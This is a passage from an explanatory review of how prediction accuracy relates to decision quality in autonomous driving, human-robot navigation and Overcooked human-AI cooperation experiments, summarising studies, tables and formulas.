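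Tran and colleagues made the same calculation for three other factors, such as whether a predictor may offer several possible paths instead of one. The four recoveries add up to 1.42 with RVO and 1.97 with DESPOT. Both sums exceed the mismatch they are supposed to explain, so the percentages are not separate shares of it.

The strong correlation in the loop may also partly reflect the difficulty of the situation, because the prediction error and the driving score come from the same runs. A car that drives into a crowded junction will probably have both worse forecasts and a worse drive. The experiment also doesn't separate the two parts of the dynamics gap, which are the car's new positions and other road users' responses to it.

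### The cost of a slow prediction

For those comparisons, the simulator waited until the predictor had finished. Tran and colleagues also tested what happens when time is limited. At 30 Hz, the simulation runs in real time. The planner has ten times as long at 3 Hz and thirty times as long at 1 Hz. These are the driving scores with DESPOT, where higher is better:

| Predictor | Time per prediction | 30 Hz | 3 Hz | 1 Hz |
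|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| Social LSTM | 0.014 s | 0.649 | 0.715 | 0.733 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |
| Social nearest neighbour | 0.248 s | 0.530 | 0.633 | 0.677 |

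In real time, the two predictors that just extend a road user's current motion did best. The neural networks in the middle of the ranking did clearly worse, and the two slowest methods came last. The differences shrank with more time. Between 30 Hz and 1 Hz, the LSTM, a recurrent neural network, gained 0.122 and overtook constant velocity, which gained only 0.008.

How much prediction speed matters depends on the planner. RVO needs only one prediction per time step, so the time limits made no difference to its results. Faster hardware would also change the figures, but even an accurate forecast can't help the car choose an action if it arrives too late.

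### A gap without reacting traffic

If the mismatch came only from other road users' reactions, it should disappear when they don't react. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) used non-reactive simulation, in which the surrounding traffic replays its recorded paths. They chose 50 scenes of 15 seconds in which the car had to deal with another road user, for example at a merge or a pedestrian crossing.

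Of the two planners used, MPCC plans around the single most likely path for each road user, while RBMPCC keeps backup plans for several possible paths. The table gives errors in metres for the best of up to six forecast paths, and driving scores on a scale of 0 to 1. The "mini" models are smaller versions of the ones above them, and the oracle is a perfect forecast taken from the recording.

| Predictor | Error on recordings | Error in the simulator | Score with MPCC | Score with RBMPCC |
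|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 1.07 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.23–3.89 | 1.52–2.93 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Lower prediction error on recordings does not always lead to better driving, even when nobody reacts to the car. MTR-Mini has only the fifth-lowest error on recordings, yet it gives the best driving of all the real predictors when paired with RBMPCC. Wayformer, the most accurate, comes second with RBMPCC and does worse than simple extrapolation when paired with MPCC. Other people's reactions therefore cannot be the only cause of the mismatch between accuracy and driving performance.

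The planner accounts for some of the collisions. Even with the oracle's perfect forecasts, MPCC caused a collision in 12% of the scenes, compared with 2% for RBMPCC. A planner that considers only one path per road user also doesn't benefit when a predictor's second guess is good.

The errors of the five most accurate predictors were also more than 50% higher in the simulator than on the recordings. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this increase mainly to the difficulty of the chosen scenes, and suggest the planner's influence on the situation may also contribute. Replay can also create strange situations, because a recorded driver who slowed down for the original car will still slow down when the simulated car is somewhere else.

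With only 50 scenes, the smaller differences in the table mean little. With RBMPCC, MTR-Mini's 2% collision rate is one scene, and the larger MTR's 8% is four. Still, the results suggest that a small improvement in accuracy may not justify a much larger model, since MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and takes 37 milliseconds per prediction instead of 60.

The two studies differ on whether a predictor's forecasts need to stay consistent from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving quality with both of their planners. Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency mattered with MPCC but much less with RBMPCC. The two Autobot models changed their forecasts the most and did worst with MPCC, which had to keep revising its plan and drove jerkily.

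The choice of planner may explain the disagreement. MPCC plans for only the most likely path, so it is vulnerable whenever a different path becomes the most likely. DESPOT plans for many possible futures, and RVO replans from scratch at each step, so it has no earlier plan to abandon. Nobody has tested this explanation by running all four planners with the same predictors.

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question scene by scene, using 9,059 real-world scenarios and a single planner. For each of three predictors, it compared accuracy in a scene with how well the car drove there. The correlations were between −0.34 and −0.40, so the car tended to drive worse where the forecasts were more accurate. One possible reason is slow traffic, which is easy to predict but lowers the part of the driving score that rewards short travel times.

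Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards accuracy in simple scenes and a wide spread of forecasts in dangerous ones. The score correlated positively but weakly with driving quality for all three predictors (0.18 to 0.27). Spread alone did not reliably indicate driving quality, since the correlation was about −0.59 for two predictors and +0.61 for the other.

### When scores on recordings do track driving

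Some tests on recordings predict closed-loop performance much better than displacement error does. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems evaluated on both an open-loop test and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with reactive traffic on 220 short routes. Among seven systems, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between displacement error and the closed-loop score (p = 0.43), but the seven pairs of values it prints give about −0.14. Neither correlation is close to statistically significant.

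The better open-loop test comes from a benchmark called NAVSIM. It takes the path that a system plans for the next four seconds and checks it against replayed traffic:

$$\text{score}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision and $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, and a failure on either can reduce the whole score to zero. The other terms reward a safe time margin before any collision ($TTC$), comfort ($C$) and progress along the route ($EP$). Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive result.

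Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. Nearly all the systems scored about 98% or more on avoiding collisions, so that measure barely distinguished them. The SafeDrive system had the best results on all three safety measures and came third on the NAVSIM score, but only fifth in the closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score.

Wang and colleagues suggest that small faults "snowball" in the closed loop. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses perhaps 2% of its NAVSIM score. Over a whole route, the same slowness can make it miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Replayed traffic can also make a risky lane change look safe, because the driver behind never has to brake.

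The correlation of 0.90 is encouraging, but it rests on eight systems that also differ in their sensors, network designs and training data. Repeated runs of one system on Bench2Drive can differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between some neighbours in the ranking. The two correlations come from different sets of systems and slightly different closed-loop scoring rules. Both open-loop tests score the path a system plans for itself, as the Hanabi loss scores an agent's own moves, so they give little evidence of how well the system forecasts other drivers.

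*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from the self-driving company Waymo, found a close link between loss on recorded driving and performance in simulation by keeping the model design fixed. The researchers trained models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. Loss on recordings fell along a power law as training compute increased. They then adapted the models to drive in a simulator that mixed replayed traffic with road users that could react. The number of failed scenarios also fell along a power law, in step with the loss.

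Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no such link because those studies compared models that differed in many ways at once. This is plausible, although Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one design. Their definition of failure also favours models that imitate human drivers well, because a scenario counts as failed if the car causes a collision or travels much further or much less far than the human driver did.

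*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) supports the general trend with results from another simulator. As training data grew, collisions fell and other closed-loop measures improved along a power law, both for drivers trained by behavioural cloning and for those trained by reinforcement learning. With behavioural cloning, the gains levelled off at about 20,000 scenes.

The results from Bouzidi and colleagues seem to contradict this, since shrinking a predictor within one family did little harm to the driving and sometimes improved it. But they compared only two sizes of each model over 50 scenes, and a separate planner chose the car's path. The Waymo models chose the path themselves, and their training compute varied more than a hundredfold. A difference of a few centimetres in displacement error may be too small to show up in 50 scenes, even if much larger improvements do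 lead to better driving.

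## Why an accurate prediction can be less useful than a wrong one

Yu and colleagues distinguish between observing and intervening. This distinction explains how a model can fit a recording well and still mislead an agent about an action that the recorded players seldom tried.

### Seeing an action and choosing it

Suppose that researchers have recorded 100 meetings in the narrow kitchen aisle. The cook with the soup stopped in 30 of them and kept walking in the other 70. The other cook watched, and entered the aisle only after seeing the first one stop. A model might predict any of these quantities:

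- **Passive prediction** is the chance that the cook with the soup stops, $P(\text{stop}\mid h)$. Here it is 0.3.
- **Conditional prediction** is the chance of a stop in those meetings where the partner entered, $P(\text{stop}\mid h,\text{enter})$. Here it is 1.
- **Interventional prediction** is the chance of a stop if an agent enters without waiting to see what the cook does, $P(\text{stop}\mid h,do(\text{enter}))$. If the cook ignores the agent, it is 0.3. If the cook always stops for someone in the way, it is 1. The recording fits both.

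Passive prediction can't tell the agent whether to enter, because it averages over whatever the recorded partners did:

$$P(a^H\mid h)=\sum_{a}P(a^A=a\mid h)\,P(a^H\mid h,a^A=a)$$

If recorded partners took an action once in a hundred times, the response to it makes up 1% of this average, so a model can get that response wrong with little loss of accuracy, as the Hanabi clone did when it lost the rare plays. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) points out that a passive model must either implicitly allow for everything the agent might do or ignore the agent's influence.

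That paper's solution is to give the predictor the agent's future path as an extra input. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows how this can go wrong. In its simulation, a human-driven car and a robot car are each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the robot car would normally give way. Instead, it plans to accelerate hard to 10 metres per second.

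Given the robot's plan, the model predicts that the human always yields and the cars never collide. But when the robot carried out the plan, the simulated human sometimes didn't yield and, when it did yield, braked much later than predicted. In the data behind the prediction, a slow car rarely speeds up like this unless the other car is already giving way, so the model treats the plan as evidence that the human will yield. A real driver, however, cannot see the plan and can react only to each movement as it happens.

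Models that make this mistake score better in tests on recordings. Tang and colleagues examined Trajectron++, a motion predictor that can take the robot car's path over the next six seconds as an input. The car's movements after the first two seconds cannot affect where other road users are before then. Yet each of the two later segments of the path contributed about a third as much as the first segment to predicting other road users' positions two seconds ahead. With this leak of future information, knowing the path improved the model's log-loss by 13.4%. Blocking the leak made the model sounder but reduced the improvement to 4.8%.

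### The lane-merging study

A model can also underestimate the agent's influence. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied a robot car in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. A simulated human driver is coming up from behind and will slow down to make room if the robot merges in front. Merging in front earns the robot the most reward. Letting the driver pass first is safe, but the robot makes less progress.

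The simulated driver repeatedly plans five steps ahead. It values forward progress and avoids other cars, lane edges, the roadside and harsh manoeuvres. It also knows the robot's current plan. The robot chooses its own plan with one of four models of this driver:

- **The goal-based model** assumes that the driver pursues goals, and it already contains the right list of them. It learns only how much weight the driver gives to each. Swamy and colleagues call this a theory-of-mind model.
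- **The black-box network** predicts the driver's actions from recent movements and the robot's plan, with no assumptions about goals. It learns from recorded responses to a robot that drove nearby at constant speed.
- **The retrained network** has the same design, but it repeatedly learns from new data that the robot collects while using it.
- **The network with ideal exploration** also receives data from a robot that plans with perfect knowledge of the driver.

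All the models first trained on the driver alone on the road. As a result, the goal-based model and the black box began with very similar predictions, but they led the robot to different plans. To see why, write $u_R$ for the robot's plan, $\hat u_H$ for the predicted plan of the driver and $R$ for the robot's total reward. The planner improves its plan by following the gradient

$$\frac{dR}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R}{\partial \hat u_H}\,\frac{\partial \hat u_H}{\partial u_R}$$

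The last factor measures how much the predicted driver responds when the robot changes its plan. In the black-box model it was close to zero, because the training data showed only drivers alone on the road, with nobody to respond to. The planner therefore treated the driver's path as fixed and merged behind. The goal-based model had learned, even from solo driving, that drivers somewhat avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down for a merging car. With this model, the robot merged in front before it had any data on interactions.

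More data of the same kind didn't help the black-box network. The recorded driver had reacted only mildly to a robot moving at constant speed, and the network couldn't extrapolate from this to the stronger reaction that a merge would cause.

Retraining didn't help either. The network predicted that the driver would not make room, so the robot waited. The driver then went past, as predicted, so retraining on the new data did not change the prediction. Collecting data with the current agent, as Ross and colleagues proposed for covariate shift, corrects errors only in situations that the agent reaches. This robot never tried the merge, so its data included no examples of the driver yielding.

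Ideal exploration supplied the missing cases. Swamy and colleagues write that the network then matched the goal-based model, although it needed about ten times as much data. According to a caption in the same paper, however, this robot still let the driver pass on average. Reinforcement learning with no model of the driver needed several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse.

The goal-based model had a large advantage because its assumptions exactly matched the simulated driver. Swamy and colleagues note that it could have failed in the same way as the black box if it had started with no penalty for collisions and had no data on influence. It also assumes that the driver knows the robot's plan, an assumption that Tang and colleagues consider dangerous on real roads.

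### When a wrong prediction gave the better plan

Swamy and colleagues then changed the driver in eight ways that broke the goal-based model's assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when another car came close behind. The most hostile one wanted to stay in front of the robot and didn't mind getting close to it.

The goal-based model did better at first with all the drivers in the comparison. The black-box model caught up in most cases, usually with help from ideal exploration, but never overtook it. The goal-based model's predictions were often wrong, but their errors happened to suit the robot's planner.

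With the hostile driver, the goal-based model predicted that the driver would slow down more than it actually did. The planner looked only a short way ahead, and over that period merging in front was not actually the best choice, but the wrong prediction made it look best, so the robot merged. Over the whole drive, merging earned more reward than waiting, because the robot spent longer on a clear road. The wrong prediction offset the excess caution caused by the planner's short horizon. The black box's reward did not improve with more data.

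This result is about reward and depends on how the researchers defined it. A merge that relies on a hostile driver braking harder than they will is a poor policy for real traffic. Swamy and colleagues also warn that in other settings the same false assumptions might combine badly with a short planning horizon.

The study used only simulated drivers and one task, which the researchers chose because influence matters in it. In an earlier version, the robot approached a driver from behind to make them change lanes, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan. The results therefore show that an accurate prediction can be less useful than a wrong one, but not how often this happens. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to perform best in general, given enough of the right data.

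### How far people make room for a robot

Real people may give a robot less room than its model assumes. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni et al., 2026) tested this with 80 participants at two sites, Michigan and Toulouse. Two people at a time built block towers at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot moved between the same tables. The robot used five approaches in turn: ignoring people, assuming they stand still, assuming they keep their current velocity, predicting their motion with a neural network, and using CoHAN, a planner that assumes people and the robot will share the work of avoiding each other.

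At both sites, lower prediction error went with lower team productivity, which was measured by how quickly the people and robot reached their goals. People moved more smoothly when the error was lower, but they didn't report less discomfort or workload. Team productivity was higher with the robot that ignored people than with the neural network or CoHAN, although people felt less discomfort with the neural network.

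Stratton and colleagues suggest that predictions with the same average error can have very different effects. If a robot underestimates someone's speed, for example, it may try to cross in front of them when there isn't time, and block their way. An equally large error in another direction might do no harm.

They also measured how much each side did to avoid a coming collision, with positive scores for moving out of the way and negative scores for moving towards a more direct collision. The robot scored 0.03 in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse, while people scored −0.04 and 0.02 towards the robot. People did not return the robot's cooperation, and in Michigan they were slightly uncooperative on average. CoHAN, which relies on equal cooperation, had an average error of 1.51 metres in Michigan, the worst of the four predictors, compared with 0.95 metres in Toulouse. The Toulouse robot weighed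 about nine times as much as the Michigan one, which may have made people more willing to yield, but the sites differed in other ways too.

Predicting too little cooperation can also make a robot wait unnecessarily. In *AToM* (2025), a study of repeated encounters between people and robots, a robot using one predictor waited at a doorway even when the person intended to let it through.

Better predictions often lead to better plans. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that a car planned better with a learned predictor than with simple extrapolation of motion, and better still when the predictor accounted for the car's own plan. But the benefit can disappear when a model's remaining errors affect the decisions that matter most.

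### When 80% accuracy beats 95%

In the kitchen example, suppose two predictors each make 100 predictions about the person's next move. Predictor A is right 95 times, but its five errors all come at moments that decide who takes the aisle. Each error leads the agent to make the wrong choice, and the team loses 10 steps. Predictor B is right only 80 times, but its 20 errors don't change what the agent should do. For example, it might predict that the person will fill the left pot when they fill the right one, but the agent's best move is to fetch a dish either way.

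| Predictor | Accuracy | Errors | Steps lost per error | Total steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| B | 80% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Predictor B is better for this agent, and would remain so until its errors wasted an average of 2.5 steps each. But the ranking depends on the task. If the agent had to bring onions to whichever pot the person was filling, B's mistakes about the pots would start to slow the agent down.

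### Scoring predictions by their effect on decisions

The table's last column is a simple decision-weighted score. In general, let $Q(h,a)$ be the reward that the team can expect if the agent is made to take action $a$ after history $h$. If $a^*$ is the best action and $\hat a$ is the one that the agent chooses using the prediction, the cost of relying on the prediction is

$$\text{regret}(h)=Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,\hat a)$$

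This averages 0.5 steps per prediction for A and zero for B over the situations the agent meets. Calculating it requires the person's responses to both $a^*$ and $\hat a$, and a recording may contain neither response.

*Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) argued that a score for driving forecasts should penalise catastrophic errors more than harmless ones, without depending on a particular planner. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) applied the same requirements to object detection. The lane-merging study suggests that a score that leaves out the planner can miss what makes a prediction useful, since the false prediction about the hostile driver was useful only because the planner was short-sighted.

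Among recent proposals, the score by Da and colleagues changes its priorities with the danger of the scene, but it doesn't check whether a prediction changed the car's action. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, come closer with *decision-relevant prediction error*. It is the average squared error over $H$ predicted steps, with a weight $w_j$ for each feature $j$ of the situation:

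$$\text{DRPE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Features that don't affect the decision have zero weight. The test used a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six features of the state, such as the key's position, matter, and six are distractions.

Two models differed by only 1% in total error, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the first and 37% of the time with the second. The second model's errors were mostly in features that mattered for reaching the goal. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error weighted by how much each feature mattered.

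Most of those models were accurate simulations to which the researchers had added controlled noise. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven models that learned from data. Of these, the one with the lowest weighted error succeeded only 4% of the time, because its predictions drifted when it ran on its own output. The researchers also knew which features mattered, and their attempt to estimate the weights from data failed.

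Another model learned only from random moves, so it rarely saw the agent pick up the key. Its average error looked small, but it never learned that picking up the key meant carrying it, and the agent never reached the goal. Wang, Fan and Huang therefore recommend measuring errors at critical events separately. The grid world contains no people, but the lane-merging robot had a similar problem because its data didn't include the event it needed to learn about.

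A robot can also limit the damage by recognising doubtful predictions. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) proposes scoring a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, because a robot may use that confidence to decide whether to act, wait or ask. Predictor A would do much less harm if its confidence dropped at the entrance to the aisle.

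Yu and colleagues propose testing the response to actions directly. The tester starts twice from the same situation, takes a different action each time, and compares the real difference in outcome with the predicted one. The black-box driver model would predict almost no difference between merging and waiting, while the real driver would behave very differently.

They also recommend reporting the *exploitability gap*, which is the reward a model predicts for the agent's chosen plan minus the reward the plan actually earns. They found essentially no published work on world models that reports it. A large gap would expose the overconfident prediction in Tang and colleagues' example, where the model predicts a clear crossing but the robot may collide. The gap would probably miss the black box's mistake in the lane-merging study, because the robot waited for the driver, as predicted. To detect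 that mistake, a tester has to try the merge as well as the robot's chosen plan.

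## Overcooked experiments: human models, trained partners and people who adapt

The lane-merging study used only simulated drivers. In Overcooked, researchers have tested agents with real people, starting with a 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues. That experiment measured how well several models predicted people's behavior and how well agents trained with those models played with people.

### Why a partner's mistake costs more in cooperation

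Programs trained through self-play, without human opponents, have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human does.

In the competitive game, the human wants the agent to get as little as possible. The agent goes right, where it will get 3 points if the human replies well and 7 if the human makes a mistake.

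In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. The agent goes left because the best outcome, 8 points, is on that side, and it assumes the human will choose it. If the human makes a mistake, both players get 1 point, the worst outcome.

The same holds for larger games. Let $u(a,b)$ be the agent's reward when it plays $a$ and the human replies with $b$, and let $a^*$ be the move the agent chooses. Whatever the human does,

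$$\text{competition: } u(a^*,b)\ \ge\ \min_{b'}u(a^*,b')=3 \qquad\qquad \text{cooperation: } u(a^*,b)\ \le\ \max_{b'}u(a^*,b')=8$$

An agent that assumes perfect play can therefore only be pleasantly surprised in competition and only disappointed in cooperation.

Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which the person is standing near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The layout makes it quicker for the person to add the onion and for the agent to deliver the soup, but the person is already going for a dish. An agent that expects the person to follow the best joint plan will go for a dish too, so nobody fills the pot.

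### Training with a cloned human

To get a more realistic partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online, in games of about 1,200 steps. They discarded incomplete games and those that scored lower than one person could have alone. This left 12 to 17 games for each of the five layouts.

They used these to train two clones per layout, one for training agents and one for testing them. Each clone chose its action from a hand-made summary of the current situation, which included details such as the distance to the nearest onion, and had no memory of earlier moves. The clones sometimes got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place.

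When playing with copies of themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person on three layouts. They did much worse on Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The main comparison was between four kinds of agent:

- **The self-play agent** trained with copies of itself.
- **The population-trained agent** came from a group of three agents that trained with one another.
- **The best response** learned to play with the training clone.
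- **The clone** played the game itself.

On most layouts, the best-response agent trained first in self-play and then gradually shifted to training with the clone. Without the self-play phase, it tended to learn little and leave the cooking to the clone.

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves, but with the test clone they struggled to match even the cloned agent. The best response did much better, though not as well as an agent trained directly with the test clone, because it had learned from a slightly wrong model of the partner.

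An inaccurate model of the partner lowered scores more for a planning program, which Carroll and colleagues could run on only two layouts. The program played well when it had the exact test clone as its model of the partner. With the training clone instead, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored little or nothing. The researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make the planning manageable, so neither side would break the loop by accident.

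### The test with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one of three agents (self-play, population-trained or best-response). The best-response agent outscored both others on three layouts and roughly matched the better of them on the other two. On some layouts, it scored significantly higher with a person than two people did together.

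An analysis of variance found a significant difference between the agents, $F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<0.01$. The best response did significantly better than the self-play agent ($p=0.01$) and the population-trained agent ($p<0.01$).

These results leave out 41 games: 15 with the best response, 15 with the population-trained agent and 11 with the self-play agent. Some were broken recordings, in which the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person hardly tried to cook and watched the agent or got in its way. The participants knew that their partner was an AI agent, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that those who hardly cooked were testing its limits.

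With these games included, the best response was still significantly better than the population-trained agent, but its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance ($p=0.06$). The paper reports the overall difference as $F(2,250)=4.10$, $p<0.01$, but the correct p-value for that result is about 0.018.

One reason to keep the games in which the person isn't trying to score is that people do test and obstruct unfamiliar machines, and recordings of two people trying to cook together contain few examples of this. Leaving these games out is also reasonable, since their scores mean little.

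### Better prediction and better teamwork

The advantage of the best response was smaller with people than with the test clone. One likely reason is that the training clone resembled the test clone more than it resembled a real person. The two tests also used slightly different agents, because Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations.

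The clones still predicted the participants far better than the self-play and population-trained agents did, as measured by cross-entropy on the games between people and agents. The true gap is larger than the reported one because the researchers raised any probability below 0.001 to that value to keep the calculation stable. This limits the loss from a single mistake to 6.9, which helped the self-play and population-trained agents most, since they made the most confident mistakes.

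This comparison fills a gap left by the Hanabi leaderboard, where the loss measures how closely an agent's own moves resemble a person's. A self-play agent learns to play with a partner that acts as it does, so its own policy is also its model of the partner. The best response uses the clone as its model of the partner. The agent with the better model of people was also the better partner for them, so prediction did help.

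With only three agents, though, the experiment can't show that prediction was the cause. The clone also behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so the best response may have done better because it practised in a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the population-trained agent should also have been more robust but wasn't much help to people. But that population had only three members, and later work found that agents trained with larger and more varied populations do much better.

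### People who learn the agent's habits

Carroll and colleagues saw people learn to work with an awkward partner within single games. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always took the same route to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in the way. People noticed this and learned to keep clear.

In Coordination Ring, these agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one particular direction for each part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The best response was more flexible. It kept to the shorter path when fetching a soup but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues present these observations as speculation because they didn't measure them.

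This kind of learning could also explain why the self-play agents did relatively better with people than with the test clone. A person can learn to work around an inflexible agent, but the clone keeps colliding with it. The best-response agent gains less from a partner's learning because it has fewer peculiar habits to learn.

A fixed model can't represent how people adapt. Given the same kitchen situation, the clone makes the same forecast in the first minute of play as in the last. A real partner's policy $\pi_H$ in the live score $J(\pi_A,\pi_H)$ changes during play, in ways that depend on the agent. Recordings of two people playing together don't show how a person learns to work with a particular agent.

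The agent's training has the same limitation. Carroll and colleagues point out that it cannot learn to take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because the clone it trains with never adapts. An agent might do well by keeping to one route that people can learn quickly, but training with the clone wouldn't reward it for being easy to learn.

### Updating on a partner within one game

An agent can also learn about its partner during play. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, proposed a way to do this without recordings of people, provided the task's goal is known.

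*Boltzmann rationality* is a common model in which people usually choose the actions that earn the most reward but sometimes make random errors. The model treats each error as independent of the others, so if someone takes a longer route to work four days in a row, it still predicts the shortest route on the fifth day.

Real people have habits, so Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same idea to whole policies instead of separate choices:

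$$p(\pi)\propto\exp\{\beta J(\pi)\}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the reward a policy can expect to earn, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours policies that earn more. Every action the person takes makes some policies more likely and others less. The forecast for the next action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is the average over all policies, weighted by how likely each one now is:

$$P(a_t\mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_t)=\int \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(\pi\mid s_1,a_1,\ldots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,d\pi$$

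A simple case has only two possible policies. In a ring-shaped kitchen, one type of cook walks clockwise with probability 0.9 on each trip, and the other with probability 0.1. At first, the agent considers the two types equally likely, so its forecast for a clockwise trip is 0.5. After it sees two clockwise trips, the probability that the cook is the clockwise type is

$$\frac{0.9^2}{0.9^2+0.1^2}=\frac{0.81}{0.82}\approx 0.988$$

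The forecast for another clockwise trip is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

But suppose that the agent has been walking anticlockwise all this time. After two collisions, the cook decides to go anticlockwise as well. This is how the forecasts develop:

| Trips seen so far | Probability of the clockwise type | Forecast for a clockwise trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One clockwise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
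| Two clockwise | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Two clockwise, one anticlockwise | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Two clockwise, two anticlockwise | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent gives the cook's change of direction a probability of only 0.11. If it acts on its forecast, it will switch to clockwise just as the cook switches to anticlockwise, and they will collide again. One anticlockwise trip isn't enough to correct the forecast, and two only return it to its starting value. The calculation is correct for a cook who belongs to one of the two types, but this cook belongs to neither. Adding a third type that changes direction after a collision would help, but the designer has to think of it.

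Laidlaw and Dragan's method covers far more than two policies. A neural network turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy, so each new list gives a different one. The researchers generated games played by 50,000 of these policies and trained a second network on those games to predict a player's next action from the game so far. Each policy can respond to where the partner is standing now, but not to what happened on earlier trips.

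They tested the predictions on Carroll and colleagues' recordings of pairs of people, using three of the five layouts. The method predicted people nearly as well as a clone trained on human games. The self-play agent and the Boltzmann rational model did no better than random guessing.

Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning that the person did nothing, so a model can score well just by predicting "stay" most of the time. Laidlaw and Dragan showed this with a version of their method that ignored the goal of the game. It appeared to match the clone until they removed the "stay" actions, and then it predicted poorly. Their full method still matched the clone's cross-entropy without those actions, though it was slightly less accurate.

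Laidlaw and Dragan then trained agents to play with cooks drawn from the distribution. These agents did consistently better than agents trained with the Boltzmann rational model, and nearly as well as the best response to a clone. Giving them a memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, even though such a memory had made the predictions possible. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are harder to train.

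Another possible reason is that the agents were tested only with a clone trained on many people's games. The clone has no memory and may lack the personal habits that make a partner's past actions worth remembering. Laidlaw and Dragan did not test the agents with people, so the value of memory in live play remains unknown.

### Varied partners instead of a human model

An agent can also prepare for people by practising with many different artificial partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, developed fictitious co-play, which also appears on the Hanabi leaderboard. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved each one before training, halfway to its final score and after training. A new agent then learned the best response to all 96 saved versions.

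Agents that train separately tend to settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round a ring. The earlier versions of these agents serve as less skilled partners. All 96 partners stay fixed while the new agent trains, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

The clumsy partners proved essential. The table gives the average number of soups delivered with new test partners, for agents trained with and without the earlier versions:

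| Test partner | With earlier versions | Without earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of separately trained agents mattered less. Deliveries with the human clone rose from 8.4 with four agents to 10.6 with 32, and then levelled off.

In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of partners. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that trained together, or a best response to a human clone ($p<0.001$ for each). The best response to the clone beat self-play, as in Carroll and colleagues' study.

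Participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the others, although its lead over the best response to the clone was narrow ($p=0.047$). Preferences did not simply follow scores, since people preferred the best response to the clone over the population-trained agent ($p=0.003$) even though teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups.

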